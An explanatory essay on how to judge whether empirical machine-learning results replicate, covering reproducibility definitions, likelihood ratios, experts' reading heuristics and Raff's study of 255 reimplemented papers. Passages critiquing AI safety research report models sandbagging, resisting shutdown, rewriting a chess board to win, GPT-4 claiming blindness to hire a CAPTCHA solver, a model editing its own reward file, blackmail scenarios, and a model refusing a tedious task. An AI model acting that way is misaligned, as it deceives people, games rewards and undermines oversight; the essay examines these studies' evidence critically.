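# Judging whether an empirical machine learning result can be trusted

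## What it means for a machine learning result to replicate

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program, called a model, learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is empirical. Researchers build a model, measure how well it does, and publish the measurement as evidence for a claim, usually that a new method beats older ones. A result replicates if it holds when other people repeat the work. Readers can rarely check this themselves, because an attempt may take a week or more and need hardware they do not have. There are also far too many papers to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014.

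Readers rely on triage heuristics, which are quick checks on visible features of a paper, such as whether the authors released their code. The usefulness of such a check depends on what "replicate" means in the case at hand and on how often comparable papers replicate overall.

### An invented paper about birdsong

Suppose a group publishes a paper on recognising bird species from recordings. The baseline, the existing method the group compares its own with, is a standard neural network trained on the original recordings. The new method trains the same network on five copies of each recording, with wind and traffic noise mixed in, and adds a filter that removes very low sounds. The group reports that accuracy rises from 81% to 84% and says this is because the network learns to ignore background sound.

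Before any of this, the group divides its recordings into three parts, called the data split. On the training data, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network's guesses match the species labels. The researchers have to choose other settings themselves, called hyperparameters, such as how loud the added noise is. They try several values and keep whichever scores best on the validation data. They score the finished network on the test data only after making these choices. If they instead tried fifty noise levels on the test data and reported the best score, part of the 84% would be luck, because one of the fifty would probably suit those recordings by chance.

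Chance also affects training, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the recordings. A number called the seed determines these choices, and with a different seed the same code might score 82.6% or 84.9%. A three-point gain from a single seed is weaker evidence than the same gain averaged over ten seeds.

Two further kinds of run show where the gain comes from. In an ablation, the group removes one component, such as the filter, to measure what it contributes. If accuracy falls to 83.5%, the filter contributed about half a point. A control removes the supposed cause, here the noise, and keeps everything else the same. Because using five copies of every recording also means five times as much training, the right control trains on five copies without noise. If that network also reaches 84%, the gain came from the extra training rather than the noise.

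### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks whether the birdsong result replicates could mean any of these:

- Does the authors' code run and give the same numbers? Checking this takes a rerun, in which someone executes the authors' own code on their own data.
- Does new code lead to the same conclusion? Checking this takes a reimplementation, in which someone writes the program afresh from the paper's description.
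- Does the conclusion hold on new data or with other models, for instance on recordings from another continent?
- Is the stated explanation right? Does the network really do better because it ignores background sound?

A paper can pass any one of these and fail the next.

A successful rerun may confirm very little. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script can recreate a table by reading previously saved numbers, without running the experiment. Even a genuine rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) list several in *Position* that a paper's text would not reveal: training on test data, stopping training according to the test score, and keeping the best of several attempts. If the birdsong group had done any of this, its code would still produce 84% on someone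 else's computer. A second team that wrote its own program and used the test recordings only for the final evaluation might get 81.5%.

A rerun can also fail when the claim is sound. Dong and his co-authors had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at a 2026 conference, STAI-X. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases it judged that the authors had nothing to clarify or repair. The data may be private, for example, or the authors may have supplied only a short demonstration because the full experiment takes too long. The agent also judged that 3 of the 48 results it did reproduce needed a clarification or repair. So a failed rerun should lower a reader's confidence only after the reader knows why it failed.

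Even if the second team's program does reach 84% on the same recordings, those recordings all came from one wood beside a motorway. Adding noise might not help at all on recordings from a quiet island. The finding would still hold for that wood, but it would not justify advising people to add noise in general.

Suppose instead that the gain appears on three continents and with two other networks. It could still come from the extra training, and without the control, repeating the experiment on new recordings would not reveal that, however many times it was done. Gundersen (2020) gives a real example in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*. Researchers have repeatedly reproduced the low error rates of deep neural networks on standard image-recognition tests, but they still dispute whether those networks outperform people at seeing.

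An award does not guarantee that a paper's results can be trusted. *Position* (2025), which proposes that conferences open a track for refutations, describes the dispute over *Privacy for Free*, an award-winning paper at the 2022 ICML conference. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a small artificial one, yields models that both perform well and protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues raised two objections that do not depend on whether the code runs. In their statistical tests, the technique protected privacy no better than a naive baseline. They also argued that an assumption in the proof made the theoretical results meaningless.

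Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility by how closely a repeat matches the original. An experiment is *outcome reproducible* if the repeat yields the same raw output, here the same species label for every recording. It is *analysis reproducible* if the output differs but the same analysis still supports the same conclusion, as when the new network scores 83.6% instead of 84% and still beats the baseline. It is *interpretation reproducible* if even the analysis differs, perhaps because the second team counts errors per species, but the conclusion is the same. Machine learning results often miss the strictest degree simply because a different graphics chip or software version can change the output.

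Gundersen also distinguishes repeating an experiment, which makes people more confident in what it found, from corroborating a hypothesis, which takes different experiments. For example, people would need to run different experiments to become more confident that noise teaches networks to ignore backgrounds.

Researchers do not use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" consistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions of the two terms from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, has swapped its definitions of the two. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), work is "reproducible" if the same data and the same tools give the same result, "robust" if the result holds with different tools,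 "replicable" if it holds with different data, and "generalisable" if it holds when both change. Gundersen instead defines reproducibility as whether independent investigators reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original authors shared. By his standard, rerunning an experiment on the same hardware has little if any value. Readers therefore need to know which check researchers ran before they can interpret a reported success rate.

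### What the authors share

Which checks are practical depends on what the authors release. Gundersen sorts the possibilities into four levels:

- **R1, description:** only the text of the paper. The second birdsong team must write the program and collect its own recordings.
- **R2, code:** the text and the program, but no recordings.
- **R3, data:** the text and the recordings, but no program.
- **R4, experiment:** text, program and recordings.

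More sharing makes a repeat easier, but the easier repeat also proves less. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, note that running the same code on the same data makes the same result likelier, though an error in either would carry over. A team that starts from the description alone is less likely to match the numbers. If it does reach the same conclusion with its own code and its own data, the conclusion cannot have depended on a bug in the original program or a quirk of the original recordings. (R4 does not rule out the harder test, of course. A team with everything in hand can still rewrite one part at a time and see what changes.)

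Sharing both code and data has become normal. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The trend may have reversed since then. Hicsonmez and colleagues found a marked drop in code sharing in 2025, though at a partly different set of five conferences.

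The four levels leave out the trained weights, which matter a great deal for large models. Without them, someone with the code and data must still pay to train the model. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Code, data and weights were all available for 33% of the papers. Another 44% lacked the weights, and 13% lacked the code. Many papers that count as R4 are therefore expensive to rerun, even though they are easy to inspect.

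### Papers and claims

The base rate is the share of comparable papers or claims that replicate. It tells the reader how likely a result is to replicate before they know anything specific about it. The rate for papers differs from the rate for claims because a paper usually makes several claims, and someone has to decide how many must hold for the paper to count as replicated.

The base rate of replication for papers depends heavily on how many of a paper's claims must replicate for the paper to count as replicated. Suppose every paper makes five claims, and each claim independently has an 80% chance of replicating. If all five must replicate, the base rate for papers is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If at least four must, it is 74%, and if only one must, it is above 99.9%. Real claims from one paper share code and data, so they tend to replicate or fail together, which moves all three figures closer to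 80%.

Whether a paper counts as replicated can depend on how many of its results must hold. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, repeated all 46 experiments from a 2012 paper by Li, Niu and Xiao. They got identical results in 37%, different numbers but the same conclusion in another 37%, and a failure in 26%, which their rules count as a partial success. Edward Raff, who reimplemented papers by hand and reported a 63.5% success rate, required 75% of a paper's claims to hold. If each experiment counts as a claim, the Li paper falls about one percentage point short of that threshold. It would easily pass if one verified claim were enough. In the ICML 2026 reproductions, 51% of papers had at least one verified claim, but only 266 of 2,226 (12%) reproduced in full, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing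 2,200 papers from ICML*.

Social scientists have measured the same gap more carefully. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Of the claims, 55.1% replicated, or 49.3% when every paper was given equal weight. The definition of success mattered far more than this weighting, with rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) studies those criteria and concludes that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a definite verdict. The same concern applies when a machine learning paper and its repeat each use one seed, at least where the claimed gain is small.

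### What a visible feature is worth

A feature helps a reader only if it is more common in papers that replicate than in papers that do not, or less common. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (share of replicating papers with the feature) ÷ (share of non-replicating papers with the feature)

Suppose 100 of 200 papers replicate, and 80 of those report results averaged over several seeds, compared with 40 of the 100 that don't replicate. Of the 120 papers with averaged results, 80 replicate, so seeing averaged results raises the estimated chance that a paper replicates from 50% to 67%. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 40%, or 2. Of the 80 papers without averaged results, only 20 replicate, so the chance falls to 25%.

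Suppose 100 papers replicate and 100 do not, and 99 papers in each group include a table of results. Of the 198 papers with a table, 99 replicate, so seeing a table leaves the chance of replication at 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1. A table may well be necessary for good work, but it does not help a reader identify good work. A reader who looked only at successful papers could easily mistake the table for an excellent sign, because nearly all of them have one.

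The odds that a paper replicates are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it does not. In general, the odds after seeing the feature equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and a ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 1, which is the 67% above. At a base rate of 12%, the same ratio raises the chance only to 21%. A reader who needs every claim in a paper to hold should therefore stay doubtful after seeing a good sign that would reassure a reader who needs only one claim to hold. The ratio may also depend on the criterion for replication, so a ratio measured on reruns may not apply to reimplementations.

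The ratios for several features can be multiplied only if the features are independent within each group of papers. Two independent features with a ratio of 2 each raise even odds to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. But careful authors tend to do many careful things at once. If two features always occur together, the second adds no information, and the chance stays at the 67% given by the first.

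## The checks that experienced readers say they use

Several researchers have published the checks they use to decide how far to believe a paper. These lists are expert opinion. The writers explain why each check ought to catch a certain failure, but most of them have not tested whether the papers that pass are the ones that replicate, so the lists give no likelihood ratios. *Some heuristics I use for deciding how much I trust scientific results* (2024), by an anonymous economist, states, "I've done nothing to test these heuristics".

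Ehud Reiter's *How can I tell if a paper is scientifically solid?* (2020) separates the checks a reader can make on a first skim from slower checks of the data and code. Reiter, who studies programs that write text, was answering a PhD student who had found many papers worthless, some of them only after a close look at the data or code. Doing the quick checks first helps readers who have more papers than they can examine closely, because they can reject some without doing the slower checks.

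### A minute with the abstract and introduction

A reader can first look for a claim precise enough to be wrong. Reiter usually discards papers that he struggles to understand or that pose no clear question, because he suspects the authors are confused about what they are trying to do. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that when he can't understand a paper, he ignores it or assumes it is wrong unless he has strong evidence to the contrary.

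A reader who applies this check can reject a sound result because its explanation is vague. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticise the paper that introduced batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network during training. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy wrote in that paper that the technique helps by reducing changes in the distribution of those signals, but they never specified how to measure the changes. Later work suggests that this explanation may be wrong, though other researchers have repeated it as fact. Batch normalisation itself works and became standard practice.

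Clear writing may also be losing its value as a sign of clear thinking. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their output seem good than at making it good, especially where the output is hard to check. If a language model can write a clear introduction for a weak paper, readers can no longer use the clarity of an introduction to tell weak papers from strong ones.

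One check is how surprising the claim is. Nanda presumes that a bold claim is false and looks for possible flaws. If he finds one and the authors have not checked whether it is real, he generally moves on. In *My research process* (2025) he estimates, from impression rather than a count, that at least 50% of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

A large effect from a small experiment deserves particular suspicion. Suppose adding noise to the birdsong recordings really improves accuracy by 1 point, but the gain measured in any single comparison varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the group publishes only gains of 4 points or more, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in fifteen will qualify, and each will exaggerate the true gain at least fourfold. The 2024 list includes this problem under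 statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. But a real breakthrough also looks too good to be true, and Nanda finds such papers among the most exciting when the authors have already answered the objections he was about to raise.

Reiter also looks for signs that the authors understand their problem. He discards papers that describe the problem in two sentences and report a 1% gain on an existing dataset, because he doubts that such a gain will carry over to other data. He distrusts reference lists that contain only old or only new work. Authors who ignore older methods, he says, sometimes build a complex neural network for a job that a few fill-in-the-blank templates would do. Honest authors can fail these checks because a conference gave them few pages or because hardly anyone has worked on the problem.

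### Ten minutes with the tables

The simplest check on the results may be whether the numbers in the abstract and text match those in the tables, though neither Reiter's list nor Lipton and Steinhardt's includes it. A mismatch can be a typing mistake, or it can mean that the authors repeated an experiment and updated only part of the paper, so that the headline result comes from a run they have since replaced. In either case, the important question is whether the claim still holds with the less favorable number.

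Several of the writers worry more about baselines. Ben Heil (2021), writing about machine learning papers in biology, says that if researchers picked their own model from 50 hyperparameter configurations, they should give the competing models a similar search. Otherwise the new method has had 50 chances to suit the data, compared with one for the old method. Nanda thinks researchers tune unevenly without meaning to, because they naturally put more effort into a new technique than into a boring baseline.

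Uneven tuning can mislead a whole line of research. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2018 study in which Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined published improvements in language modelling, the task of predicting text. Earlier papers had credited the gains to new network designs, but Melis and his co-authors showed that better hyperparameter tuning explained them. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

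A reader can often check a baseline by looking up the score its developers published. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven popular papers on improving the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Most of the papers gave the original model a much lower score than its developers or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the newly trained model scored lower than the original model did when evaluated correctly. The gap can have an innocent cause, such as a different prompt or a stricter way of extracting answers. But then the training may only have taught the model to format its answers, which is a much smaller discovery than better reasoning.

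Experienced readers also check how many seeds the researchers used and how much the scores vary between them. On a test with 30 questions, one more right answer adds 3.3 points, so a small gain from one run can easily be luck. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Michael Lones (2021) tells researchers to evaluate a model several times and not to assume that a bigger number means a better model. Reiter expects to see p-values and is suspicious without them. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.) Researchers who train one very large model may be unable to afford a second run, which doesn't make them careless but does make their evidence weaker.

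Nanda does not think a p-value just under the customary 0.05 is worth much, and he has replication data from psychology to support this. In 103 replication attempts, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. These rates may not carry over to machine learning, where a p-value computed over seeds accounts only for random variation between training runs, not for the choice of dataset or the tuning. Still, they suggest that it is useful to check how small the p-value is, and not only whether a paper reports one.

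A reader can also ask within ten minutes whether the result has a more mundane explanation. Nanda says one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he sees a simple and boring explanation that the authors did not test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds this fault in research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. One example is an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which a model gave more wrong answers about hazardous subjects when its instructions told it to. The researchers who ran the experiment warned governments that sandbagging could undermine safety tests. Summerfield and his co-authors reply that anyone would expect this result from a model that follows instructions.

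They also suggest a control that might work better. In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. They could give it similarly conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as telling it to recommend dessert A and also telling it that dessert B is superior. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is little evidence of a wish to survive.

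For a method with several new parts, the equivalent check is an ablation, which tests the parts separately. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors often propose many changes without doing this, when a single change sometimes produces the whole gain. But they call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Their example is the breakthrough paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, which combined multiple techniques without ablations. Several of those techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but the result was so large, and the runs so expensive, that Lipton and Steinhardt doubt it would have been worth waiting for ablations.

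The last check is to read how the researchers counted their results. *Paper-Reading for Gears* recommends ignoring what scientists say about their experiment and looking at what they did and measured. Summerfield and colleagues do this with a report that AI models "often" hack a chess program when losing to it. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which they accept as support for the claim, but another, DeepSeek R1, did so in 8%. The report's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model may just have played badly.

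### An hour with the data and code

Reiter often finds that code does not match the paper, for example because the authors left out an important step in preparing the data. He knows of no shortcut for detecting this. A reader with an hour can pick one number from the main table and trace it back through the code to the run that produced it. If the number comes from a saved file that no script creates, its origin is still unknown. Honest authors often release untidy code, or break something while tidying it after publication, so a failed trace is a reason to write to them before concluding that they were dishonest.

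The same trace can expose leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or its designers before the test. Lones gives the example of a common step that looks harmless, rescaling each variable using its mean and range before training. If researchers compute the mean and range from the whole dataset, the training data carry information about the test data, and the test score may be too high. Researchers should compute both from the training data alone.

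Data can also have problems that the code doesn't reveal. Reiter suggests asking a subject expert to look at the dataset, because researchers often download data they don't understand well. He would also use the data himself and follow up anything odd, such as test examples that closely resemble training examples, or text that is surprisingly clean and consistent. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025), he advises researchers to spend an hour or two looking through their data, the system's output and the evaluation's output, which he says will catch many bugs but not all. An outside reader can do the same if these files have been released, though researchers may have no right to release medical records.

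Reading raw outputs is particularly useful for checking claims that a model cannot do something. *My most common advice for junior researchers*, by an AI safety researcher, describes asking the model Claude Opus 4 to write out every step of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with ten discs. The model called the task "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused, but its reply showed that it could implement the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Someone who saw only a score of zero could have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The post mentions other accidents that summary scores can hide, including a study in which the researchers had left the model's reasoning switched off. It therefore recommends that researchers publish examples of their data so that readers can make quick checks themselves.

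Readers can't detect some failures in an hour of reading. For example, authors might have tried 100 test sets and reported only the one that worked best. Reiter thinks the only real way to find out is to repeat the whole experiment.

### What a failed check should lead to

The writers disagree most about how much a single fault should count against a paper. Reiter and Nanda, who are deciding what to read, will both drop a paper over one serious fault. Lipton and Steinhardt say that a paper is not bad just because it shows one of the patterns they describe, and they call their standards strong heuristics that authors should set aside when an idea cannot be shared otherwise. *The hard part isn’t noticing when papers are bad* goes further and criticises readers, including AI safety researchers, who find one or two issues and dismiss a paper out of hand. Finding a "gotcha" is easy, but working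 out whether it affects the paper's core claims takes time. The post accepts that an obvious flaw left unaddressed is some evidence of careless authors, and that many papers have fatal flaws.

Both positions are reasonable, but for different decisions. A reader choosing ten papers out of two hundred can tolerate rejecting some good ones. Before announcing that a result is false, a reader needs to be more careful and should first work out how the claim would change if the flaw were corrected.

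Experienced readers also disagree about single examples. Reiter is not impressed by papers that give only numbers, and wants a case study or an analysis of errors. Summerfield and colleagues distrust anecdotes. Their best example is OpenAI's published account of testing GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Nanda recommends showing randomly selected examples, but considers one trustworthy example enough when a paper claims only that something can happen.

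Much alignment research uses elaborate experiments to show that an AI system could behave badly, but not how likely it is to do so. *Demo papers* (2025) calls these "demo papers". In one, researchers trained a model on increasingly problematic tasks, after which it very occasionally edited the file that computed its own reward, often telling the user that it had. The post recommends being a little more charitable than usual about a strange set-up and a little more sceptical about what the result implies for the real world. Summerfield and colleagues are less charitable, arguing that researchers often write scenarios that push the model towards the behaviour they then report. This is a bigger problem for claims about what a model tends to do, because a contrived scenario can show only that the model is able to do something, such as blackmail someone.

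Some checks are useful in one field but not in another. Reiter automatically dismisses any paper that tests on synthetic data. That rule is sensible for programs that must write for real readers, but it would also exclude most of the scheming studies, whose scenarios are invented. The 2024 list ranks experimental evidence first, ahead of observational evidence such as surveys. That should help a reader choose between papers in economics or nutrition, but it hardly helps in machine learning, where nearly all papers report experiments.

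### Reputation

The quickest check is to look at who wrote a paper, where they work, which venue accepted it and how often others cite it. The best argument for this check is that much of an experiment is hidden from readers, including how many test sets the authors tried. A record of results that held up is at least indirect evidence of how they conduct the hidden parts. Nanda gives a related reason for caring about competence. When researchers report that a promising method failed, the method may be bad or they may have implemented it badly, and it is hard to learn anything from the failure without evidence that they knew what they were doing.

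The 2024 list uses a different kind of reputation, which is whether people rely on the result and would suffer if it were wrong. Its author trusts the main results of auction theory because governments and companies use them to earn billions and would notice if they failed. By this reasoning, adoption should count for more than citations, because engineers who build on a method find out whether it works, whereas researchers can cite a paper without trying anything in it. Wide use supports only the part that people use, so engineers who rely on batch normalisation have tested the technique but not the original paper's explanation of why it works.

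Some experienced readers doubt that a venue's reputation shows a paper is sound. Reiter recalls that when he did his PhD in the late 1980s, he could assume that a paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, was probably sound. By 2020 he found both excellent and atrocious papers there. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that rapid growth has left too few experienced reviewers, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add equations because reviewers take them for technical depth. Nanda calls peer review "notoriously terrible for seeking truth" and points to an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, which gave some papers to two sets of reviewers and compared their decisions, with results he describes as not great. Disagreement between reviewers makes acceptance a noisy signal, but it can still carry some information.

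An author's reputation does not guarantee that a paper is correct. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper introducing Adam, a very widely used training method, contained a theorem whose proof was later shown to be incorrect. They deliberately took their examples from their own work and that of established researchers they admire, to spare junior ones, so the examples cannot show whether well-known researchers make mistakes more or less often than others. The seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined have the same limitation. All were popular, with between 100 and more than 3,000 likes on the social network X, and there was no comparison group of obscure papers.

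Agreement among respected people can be less independent than it looks. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers on scheming, and they warn of groupthink. Papers from such a group are weaker support for a claim than the same number from unconnected researchers. *Paper-Reading for Gears* gives an example from biology. Review articles and even textbooks attribute the stiffening of ageing arteries to a change in the ratio of two proteins, collagen and elastin, but most studies that measured the ratio directly found no significant change with age. Lones raises the same concern about datasets, which researchers sometimes use only because they are easy to get.

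Reputation probably helps most before a reader has looked at anything else. If a laboratory's name is a good sign because the laboratory tunes its baselines properly, the name adds little once the reader has confirmed that this paper's baselines are well tuned. It then matters mainly for what the reader still cannot see. Edward Raff found that a paper's venue did not predict whether he could reimplement it.

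## Features of 255 papers that one researcher tried to reimplement

Testing the checks that experienced readers recommend requires recording the features of many papers, trying to replicate all of them, and comparing the successes with the failures. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, could do this because he had kept records for years while writing JSAT, a library of machine learning programs. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he used those records to test which features of a paper are associated with successful replication.

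Gundersen and Kjensmo had earlier put the reproducibility of AI papers at 26%, but they scored what the papers documented and did not try to reproduce the results. Raff wanted to know whether such documentation affects reproducibility.

### What counted as a success

Raff tried to implement 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017, each proposing at least one new method. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and did not consult the original code. He excluded papers whose code he had seen before succeeding, as well as papers by people close to him, such as coworkers and friends.

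The researcher counted a paper as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He would accept a 300-fold speed-up as confirming a claimed 700-fold one, because such figures depend heavily on how efficiently someone writes the code. If a paper claimed that its method beat several others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged generated images by eye. By these rules, 162 papers (63.5%) succeeded.

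He also recorded 26 features of each paper, which took about 20 minutes per paper. They ranged from the number of pages to whether the paper "looks intimidating" at first glance. He tested each feature separately for a relationship with success, and ten were significant at the customary 0.05 level.

### What went with success

Raff's appendix gives the counts for most features, and the likelihood ratios below follow from them.

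| Feature | Papers | Successes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: excellent | 45 | 45 (100%) | no failures |
| Readability: good | 78 | 70 (90%) | 5.0 |
| Readability: OK | 57 | 33 (58%) | 0.8 |
| Readability: low | 75 | 14 (19%) | 0.13 |
| Mainly empirical | 80 | 66 (83%) | 2.7 |
| Balanced | 91 | 65 (71%) | 1.4 |
| Mainly theoretical | 84 | 31 (37%) | 0.34 |
| Hyperparameters stated | 192 | 138 (72%) | 1.5 |
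| Hyperparameters partly stated | 8 | 3 (38%) | 0.34 |
| Hyperparameters not stated | 55 | 21 (38%) | 0.35 |
| Authors' code released | 136 | 92 (68%) | 1.2 |
| Authors' code not released | 119 | 70 (59%) | 0.8 |

Stated hyperparameters are only weak evidence that a paper can be reimplemented, because most of the papers that failed had stated them too. Missing hyperparameters are stronger evidence of failure, since a paper that omits them has a 38% chance of success, compared with the study's base rate of 63.5%.

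Every paper in the sample had to propose and test a method, including the theoretical ones. Raff called a paper theoretical if it contained formal proofs or gave mathematical reasons for its design. He called it balanced if it also dealt with practical matters, for instance through ablations or a complete account of its hyperparameters. The low success rate of theoretical papers is therefore no evidence that their theorems are wrong. It partly reflects the hyperparameter result, since a complete account of hyperparameters could lead Raff to call a paper balanced instead of theoretical.

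Raff succeeded more often with papers that had more tables per page (p = 0.010), while graphs made no significant difference. He suspects that tables help because they give the implementer exact numbers to aim at, which are hard to read off a curve. He succeeded less often with papers that had more equations per page (p = 0.004). He found a significant link between equations and a paper's readability, but not between equations and the difficulty of the algorithm. The papers he rated excellent for readability averaged 2.25 equations per page, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest.

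Raff failed more often with methods that were harder to implement. He succeeded with 80% of those that took up to 500 lines of code and 47% of those that took more than 1,500. Computing needs lowered his success rate only when they were very large. He succeeded with 63% of the papers that needed an ordinary desktop computer, which matches his overall rate, and with 24 of the 29 that needed one consumer graphics card. He failed with all ten that needed a cluster of machines, although he had access to one. He wonders whether authors leave out too much about how they set up their clusters.

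His success rate also varied widely by subject. He successfully reimplemented 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the ten on Bayesian methods or fairness. He cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because he is not an expert in all of these subjects.

### The odd result for pseudocode

Pseudocode is an outline of a program written for people instead of computers. It ought to help someone who has to write the program, and conferences and reviewers often encourage it. Raff found a significant relationship (p = 0.0002), but not a simple one:

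- With no pseudocode, 58 of 79 papers succeeded (73%).
- With a terse list of steps, 23 of 57 did (40%).
- With ordinary pseudocode, 67 of 102 did (66%).
- With pseudocode nearly as detailed as real code, 14 of 17 did (82%).

The terse lists are hard to follow because a step may only refer to an equation three pages earlier, so the implementer has to keep moving between parts of the paper. About half of the papers with these lists got Raff's lowest readability score. Authors who use no pseudocode have to explain the method in some other way, and they often do it well. Of those 79 papers, 24 got his highest score, though some of the 79 may also describe methods too simple to need an outline.

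A reader learns almost nothing about whether a paper can be reimplemented by checking only whether it has pseudocode. Raff successfully reimplemented 59% of the papers with pseudocode of any kind, a lower rate than for papers with none. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet obscure this by summarising Raff's main finding as being about readability, "meaning clear implementation details and informative pseudocode".

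### Authors who answered questions

Raff calls a reply from the authors the most predictive single attribute in the study. He wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reimplemented 22 of the 26 papers for which at least one author replied, and one of the 24 for which nobody did.

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, start from the outcomes. Authors had replied for 22 of the 23 successes (96%) and for 4 of the 27 failures (15%):

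likelihood ratio of a reply = (22 ÷ 23) ÷ (4 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.5

The base rate among these 50 papers was 46%, or odds of 0.85 to 1. Multiplying by 6.5 gives odds of 5.5 to 1, an 85% chance. Silence was even more informative, with a ratio of (1 ÷ 23) ÷ (23 ÷ 27), or about 0.05, which cuts the odds to about a twentieth. These estimates are rough because they come from only 50 papers. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 6.5 runs from about 2.6 to 16.

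These ratios don't generalize to every paper whose authors answer an email. Raff succeeded with 68% of the papers whose authors he did not contact, but with only 46% of the 50 whose authors he did. He says he often wrote to ask about unclear notation or missing details, so the 50 probably include many papers he was already struggling with.

It is also unclear whether the replies caused the successes. *Position* treats them as the cause, reporting that reproducibility rises to 85% when the original authors help. But Raff counted any reply to any email as a yes, whether or not it helped. There are at least three other explanations. Authors who reply may be the ones who kept good records and wrote careful papers. Authors who know that a result is shaky may prefer not to discuss it. And Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Finding out would take an experiment in which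 someone collected replies for many papers and passed on a random half of them to the implementers.

If the authors' replies worked by supplying missing details, the 22 successes don't show that a reader could have reimplemented those papers from the text alone.

### What did not predict success

Success had no significant relationship with the publication venue (p = 0.342), the type of venue (such as journal or workshop), or the year of publication (p = 0.964). Raff takes the result for year to mean that machine learning either has no reproducibility crisis or has had one for decades. Having an appendix, looking intimidating, using a toy problem as an illustration, and including figures that explain the idea also made no significant difference. Raff had expected the last two to matter because he finds them useful when he reads.

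Citations may be more informative than the venue. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) found that, among the same papers, those he had successfully reimplemented were cited at a higher rate. Researchers may cite a method more because they can get it to work, in which case the citations come too late to help judge a new paper. He also noticed that he regularly succeeded with some authors' papers and regularly failed with others', even when both released code, but he did not include authors as a feature.

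The most surprising null result is for released code (p = 0.213). Since Raff never used the code, its release could matter only as a sign of what kind of paper the authors had written. He thought the effect could go either way, because authors who share code may care more about replication, or may leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code. The result is little evidence of how much code helps someone who runs it, so it is compatible with the large effect that Gundersen and colleagues found when they did use released code.

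The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a relationship. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, with a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.5, so code could be a slight good sign or no sign at all. Raff's exclusion rule may also have made papers with code look more reproducible than they were. He excluded any paper whose code he looked at after getting stuck, but if he got stuck on a paper without code, he counted it as a failure.

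### How much weight the results can bear

Raff made all 255 attempts himself, and he acknowledges that a researcher with another background might find different papers easy or hard. Much of the work was for JSAT, and he began with well-known algorithms that others had already implemented many times and explained in lecture notes. Someone working from the paper alone might therefore have a success rate below 63.5%.

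The sample is also old. Deep learning dominates the field today, but only 28 of the papers use it, and the attempt failed for just one of those. One failure is too few to show which features go with failure in deep learning papers.

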